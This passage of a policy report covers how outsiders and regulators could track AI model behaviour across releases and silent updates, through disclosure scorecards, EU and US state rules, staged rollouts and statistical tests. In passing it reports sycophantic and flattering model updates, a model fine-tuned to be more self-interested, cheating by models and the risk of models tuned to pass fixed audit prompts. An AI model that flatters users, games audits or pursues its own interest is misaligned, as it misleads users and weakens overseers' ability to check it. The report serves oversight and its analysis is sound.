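It is much less clear that the market as a whole works this way. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, sets out what would have to be true for evolutionary theory to apply to competing model lineages:

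- each model's weights stay fixed while it competes
- its success depends only on how well it performs, and not on which other models are common
- more successful models are more likely to become parents, in proportion to their success
- descendants inherit their parent's characteristics, apart from mutations
- the next generation depends only on the present one
- the tasks that people set stay roughly the same

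Dalla Riva considers these assumptions more plausible for small experimental populations than for commercial markets. Usage data support that doubt. Programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year, so the mix of tasks changed. Performance does not fully determine success either. In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used more on OpenRouter than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Fradkin notes that it cost more and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60.4% against 72.9%). Gemini's request limit explains part of this gap. OpenAI decides when most ChatGPT users change models, and it can alter a model's weights while the model is in service.

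The Price equation can still describe past changes, because it holds whatever caused the shares to move. But its selection term is not evidence that the market favours a particular value, and cannot be used to predict future changes.

### The missing measurement

No public source appears to combine usage shares with repeated measurements of behaviour. The OpenRouter studies, the citation data and the Ollama scans contain no behavioural tests, and behavioural studies such as *DelusionEval* don't measure how much people use each model. So nobody outside the companies can fill in the table above with real numbers for flattery, refusals or political stance across the market.

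As a rough limit, replacement can change the overall rate by no more than the share of use that moved multiplied by the largest gap between the models' rates. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4's rate of delusional replies was 34.7 percentage points lower than GPT-4o's. If 40% of use had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, replacement could have lowered the overall rate on those test conversations by at most 13.9 points. A larger fall would have to come partly from updates or a change in the test.

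Outsiders could assemble the missing data for OpenRouter. Fradkin collected the daily shares from public web pages, and a tester could run the same prompts every month on the models that handle most of the traffic. The result would describe the choices of developers and enthusiasts. Only the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini know how much use each version of those products gets.

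## Disclosure and monitoring rules for releases and for updates

Besides usage figures, outsiders need AI companies to tell them which version they are testing and when it last changed. The Silent Updates Scorecard (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) measures how much of this information companies make public. New laws require some disclosure, but they cover new models much more clearly than changes to existing ones.

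### What providers disclose

The scorecard uses 29 questions to assess the public documents of nine companies that sell access to their own models, from OpenAI and Google to the smaller Cohere and AI21. The companies averaged 16.4 of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest (23) and Meta lowest (8).

| Practice | Providers (of nine) |
|---|---|
| Gives different versions different names | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
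| Documents names that customers can pin to one snapshot | 5 |
| Allows outsiders to benchmark its models | 3 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot that it evaluated | 1 |
| Lets outsiders match an API response to the evaluation of that snapshot | 0 |

GPT-5 is an example of the last two gaps. OpenAI's system card reports results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", while the API offers a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card does not connect these names, so a customer can't tell which results apply to the snapshot. Anthropic names the snapshot it evaluated, but customers still have to trust that the API is running it. In addition, some of Anthropic's figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

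Updates are harder to follow than releases. Eight of the nine companies keep a changelog, but only three or four (the paper gives both numbers) describe changes in the behaviour of existing models. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

Better identification is possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each version with a hash, a code calculated from its contents, so any change to the contents produces a different code. Users still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

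The totals are less informative than the individual answers. Cohere scored 22 points, almost as many as OpenAI, although Cohere's terms of use forbid benchmarking. One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would disagree. The scorecard measures what companies disclose, so a company with a low score may still keep careful internal records.

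### Three triggers for disclosure

Rules often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either word. Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers:

- **Capability.** A company would have to repeat its full evaluation if a change moved benchmark scores past a set threshold, significantly altered refusals on a fixed safety test, or introduced a dangerous capability.
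- **Behavioural drift.** It would have to update its documentation if answers to a large, fixed set of prompts moved past a set threshold.
- **Component change.** It would have to log any change to the system prompt, safety classifiers, routing, tools, reasoning budget or similar parts within a fixed period.

The component trigger is the easiest to apply because it needs no measurement. It would cover the thinking-time changes of January 2026 and probably the code that added outdated instructions to Grok. But a log entry made a week later would not have helped anyone during Grok's 16-hour failure.

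The other two triggers need thresholds. Abraham and Bucknall describe theirs as illustrative and leave others to calibrate them. A threshold is useful only if the test can detect a change of that size. Kaplan's self-interest test, for example, would have needed roughly three to five times as many stems to detect a 5-point change in Llama reliably.

The comparison also needs a fixed starting point. If the threshold is 5 points and each of five updates raises the flattery score by 4, no update crosses the threshold when compared with the version just before it, but the second is already 8 points above the last fully evaluated version.

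Under the proposal, new weights would require no log entry or other action if both measured changes stayed below their thresholds, even though changing one line of the system prompt would always require a log entry. Adding weights to the list of components would fix this. The proposal also might not have required OpenAI to repeat its evaluation after the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Unless the safety test covered flattery, the update might have set off only the drift trigger, which would have required OpenAI only to update a document.

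Companies could also train their models to do well on the fixed prompts while behaviour on other prompts drifted. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving auditors secret ones, which would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Secret prompts are of little use if auditors are not allowed to run them, so the proposal includes legal protection for benchmarking in the public interest.

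### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models and stricter ones on providers of models with "systemic risk". Training a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations is enough to put it in the systemic-risk group (Chan, 2026, *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*). The European Commission's AI Office can begin enforcing the rules for new models in 2026 and for existing models in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

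Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a full assessment of systemic risks before a model's release. The company must also send the AI Office a report explaining why it considers those risks acceptable.

The company must update the report if it has reason to believe that a change has materially undermined this explanation. The code's examples include further post-training, new tools, more computing power for each answer and new uses of the model. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and report before release. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate, so returning to a previous version should be fairly quick.

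For a company's most capable models, the code also requires an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed. This is slow compared with the pace of replacement; GPT-5.3 Instant, for example, was ChatGPT's default for only two months.

The initial report must include the system prompt. The code does not make clear which prompt it means when a company uses several, and Chan argues that the requirement covers the prompts for every product the company builds on the model. Otherwise the AI Office could miss differences between them. Grok 4's chat prompt, for example, told the model to be non-partisan on certain political questions, while its API prompt did not. A company doesn't automatically have to file a new report when it changes a prompt, but it would have to if the change undermined its explanation.

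These rules could have covered the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI retrained the model and its tendencies changed. But the duty depends on systemic risks, such as a model escaping human control or helping to make weapons, and OpenAI could have argued that the model's flattery did not affect those risks.

A company that modifies someone else's model can also become responsible for it. According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2025), the Commission's main indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. This threshold is a poor guide to value change. For example, Kaplan made a small model much more self-interested by fine-tuning it on 6,000 answers, which takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used in the original training.

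### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, who must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments.

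The law does not define "substantially modified". Instead, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they decide whether a modification is substantial. From 2027, the state will review several of the law's definitions each year, but "substantially modified" is not on the list of terms to review.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) is almost identical to California's on the duty to report and on the developer's own test of a substantial modification. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3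 million for each later one, and breaking the developer's own framework counts as a violation. This gives developers a reason to define a substantial modification narrowly.

New York also requires large developers to register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state began accepting registrations on 10 November. Developers must renew their registration every two years, or sooner if the information in it changes materially. But the registration contains company details such as owners, addresses and contacts, so updating a model would not normally require a renewal. The responsible state office can add reporting requirements, so it could require a log of updates.

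| Rule | New model | Modified model | Changed system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, for models with systemic risk | Full assessment and report to the AI Office | The same, if the change undermines the earlier explanation | Initial report includes the prompt; new report only if the change undermines the explanation |
| SB 53, California | Public transparency report | The same, if "substantially modified" | Not mentioned |
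| RAISE Act, New York, from 2027 | Public transparency report | The same, if "substantially modified" | Not mentioned |

Neither state law requires a developer to measure flattery or political slant, even in a new model. Both define catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The laws apply to companies that train models, so a company that only hosts models has no duty to report a new content filter.

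A rule about behaviour avoids the difficulty of defining what counts as a modification. Chip Dispatch reports that Hochul signed a law in October restricting sycophantic and emotionally manipulative chatbot responses to minors from June 2027. If a chatbot starts flattering children, such a rule can apply whether the cause is a new model, new weights or a new prompt. This gives the company a reason to monitor all three, but someone still has to decide how much flattery the rule allows.

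### Approving updates in advance

Medical regulators can also handle frequent updates by approving planned changes in advance. In December 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. A manufacturer submits a plan with its device. If the FDA approves both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one.

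The plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make. The second explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update, including the results the new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. For example, the maker of software that finds fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it still finds at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed test set. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

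A similar plan for a chatbot could allow regular retraining as long as flattery, refusals and responses to people in distress stayed within stated limits. OpenAI had tested several changes in the GPT-4o update separately and found each one beneficial. A plan that required testing the combined version against a limit on flattery could have stopped the release.

The comparison with medical devices has limits. Fracture-detection software has one intended use, and doctors can check its answers, while people use a chatbot for almost anything. Experts also disagree less about whether a bone is broken than about whether an answer is too flattering. A plan can limit only behaviour that someone has thought to measure.

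None of the AI laws above creates such an approval process. The closest equivalent is in the EU code, which requires companies to state in advance what would invalidate their explanation of why the risks are acceptable. A company could use this to set numerical limits, but the code doesn't require it to, and the AI Office doesn't approve a range of future updates.

### Monitoring a replacement

The best time to measure the effect of a replacement is while both models are in service. A provider or auditor should ask both the same questions in the same period, with the precautions on wording and judging described earlier, and run some of the tests through the chatbot itself. Testers should save the old model's answers and the full requests before the provider retires it.

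The overlap can last longer than the original provider intends. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service planned to keep it until 10 September, 143 days later. Testers can use such a copy, but they should first compare the model on both hosts while both still offer it, in case the hosts run it differently.

If testers compare each model only with its successor, their estimates of total change become less precise over several generations. If each comparison has a standard error of 2 points, adding up four independent comparisons, from model A to model E, gives a standard error of 4 points (2 × √4). The smallest change testers could reliably detect between A and E would then be about 11 points. If they could still run A and compare it directly with E, it would be under 6 points.

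Old and new models can be compared directly only if companies keep the old ones. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. This makes later tests possible, but the commitment does not guarantee outsiders access to retired models. Auditors would also need the old system prompts, classifiers and software.

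Storing a retired model is cheap because even one with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Keeping it ready to answer requests is expensive because it occupies specialised chips. A company could limit that cost by running retired models for auditors for only a few days each quarter.

Under the EU code, the company must also protect a model's stored weights from theft until it publishes or deletes them, unless a more capable model already has public weights. This exception will often cover old models as public models improve.

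The code gives auditors less help with access to old models. It requires companies to give independent evaluators free access to the versions on the market that are most capable in the relevant area of risk, and to versions with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. These rules don't cover models that have left the market. Companies must keep documentation for ten years, but auditors can't run new tests on a model using its documentation alone.

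### Monitoring an update

Updates can happen on any day, so testers need a schedule. They can run one of the cheap change-detection tests every hour or day. They can ask a fixed set of behavioural questions every week, and again after any detected change or new entry in the company's log. They should also ask a reference model with downloaded weights the same questions through the same software. If its scores also change, the fault is probably in the test.

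A daily test at the usual 5% significance level would raise about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05) if nothing changed. If testers repeat the test with new answers after each significant result, and count only results that are significant both times, they can expect about one false alarm a year. Repetition also makes real changes easier to miss, because a test with an 80% chance of detecting a change has a 64% chance of detecting it twice in a row. Serious changes, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm, therefore justify action after the first alarm.

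A company should log the exact time of each change, the products and subscription plans it affects, the part of the system that changed, and the old and new versions. When a safeguard changes, the company may need to withhold details that would help people evade it, but it can still publish the time and type of change. Such a log would have let Cen and colleagues check whether Anthropic or OpenAI had changed anything on 3 September 2024.

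Providers, unlike outsiders, can give an update to a small, randomly chosen group of users first. Both versions then run at the same time with similar users, so neither the news nor a change in who uses the product can explain a difference between the versions. Samwald and colleagues include gradual access among their examples of safety measures.

A small share of traffic is often enough to detect a change in behaviour. Suppose a harmful behaviour occurs in 1% of conversations and an update raises this to 1.5%. Detecting the increase with 80% probability takes about 7,700 independent conversations with each version. A service with a million conversations a day could collect them in less than a day by sending 1% of its traffic to the update.

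The company should decide in advance which results will stop the rollout. Those results should cover more than what users like, which is all that OpenAI's A/B tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o measured. A short trial can't show harm that develops over weeks, so the company should keep some users on the old version longer and continue the comparison.

To roll back an update, a company needs the old weights, prompts and software in working order. It should also check that the old version is acceptable, since the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too.

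### Measuring the whole

To find out what users encounter overall, the provider can weight each version's results by its share of use on each subscription plan, then split any change into its parts as described above.

Weighting also shows where more testing would help. Suppose three models have 70%, 25% and 5% of use, and the standard error of each model's result is 3 points. The standard error of the overall rate is then:

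3 × √(0.70² + 0.25² + 0.05²) ≈ 2.2 points

Halving the error for the largest model reduces this to 1.3 points, while halving it for the smallest makes almost no difference. The smallest model still needs testing, though, because its users may be unusually vulnerable. A sensible plan sets a minimum number of tests for every model and gives the rest to the most widely used.

Companies may regard exact usage shares as commercial secrets, but rounded shares would still be useful. If two models account for all use and the company rounds each share to the nearest 5%, each published share is within 2.5 percentage points of the true one. Given the 34.7-point gap in delusional replies between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the error in the overall rate would be less than 0.9 points.

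### Major releases or continuous checks

One argument for concentrating on major releases is that thorough evaluation takes expert staff, long conversations and outside testers, and companies can't repeat all of it for every edited prompt. Launches and retirements also made up more than half of the entries in OpenAI's release notes from January to October 2026. The largest known changes in some behaviours, such as the near-disappearance of cheating in Claude, came with new releases.

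Heavy requirements for every update could also make products less safe. If a company had to run a full evaluation before correcting a prompt, a fault like Grok's would last longer, and the company might put off small improvements until the next release. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to object to higher compliance costs, greater exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. The flexibility objection is strongest for urgent repairs. Rules could let a company make these immediately if it logs and tests them afterwards.

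The case for continuous checks is that a release evaluation covers only the system as it was at release. The GPT-4o and Grok failures both came from updates, which can reach users much faster than a new model that they have to choose.

The change-detection tests described above cost little to run, and a behavioural test is also affordable. If a model writes 500 tokens in reply to each of 180 questions, at $10 per million tokens, one run costs 90 cents and daily runs cost about $330 a year, excluding the cost of the judge. The larger expense is the time people spend investigating alarms, which no public study appears to have measured.

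These arguments support doing both, with a different depth of testing for each. Full evaluations belong before major releases and after any update that routine checks show has substantially changed behaviour. The EU code already has this structure, combining lighter evaluations at chosen points and monitoring after release with a full assessment when their results call for one. Its main weakness for monitoring values is that it covers only systemic risks.

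If regulators could add only one requirement, a good choice would be a public, dated log of every change to weights, prompts, classifiers and routing. Companies already need these records to undo faulty updates, so publishing them should cost little, and outsiders could use them to decide when to test. Testing would still be necessary because a company's account of a change may not reveal its effects. OpenAI announced its April 2025 update on the day it began and described it as an improvement.
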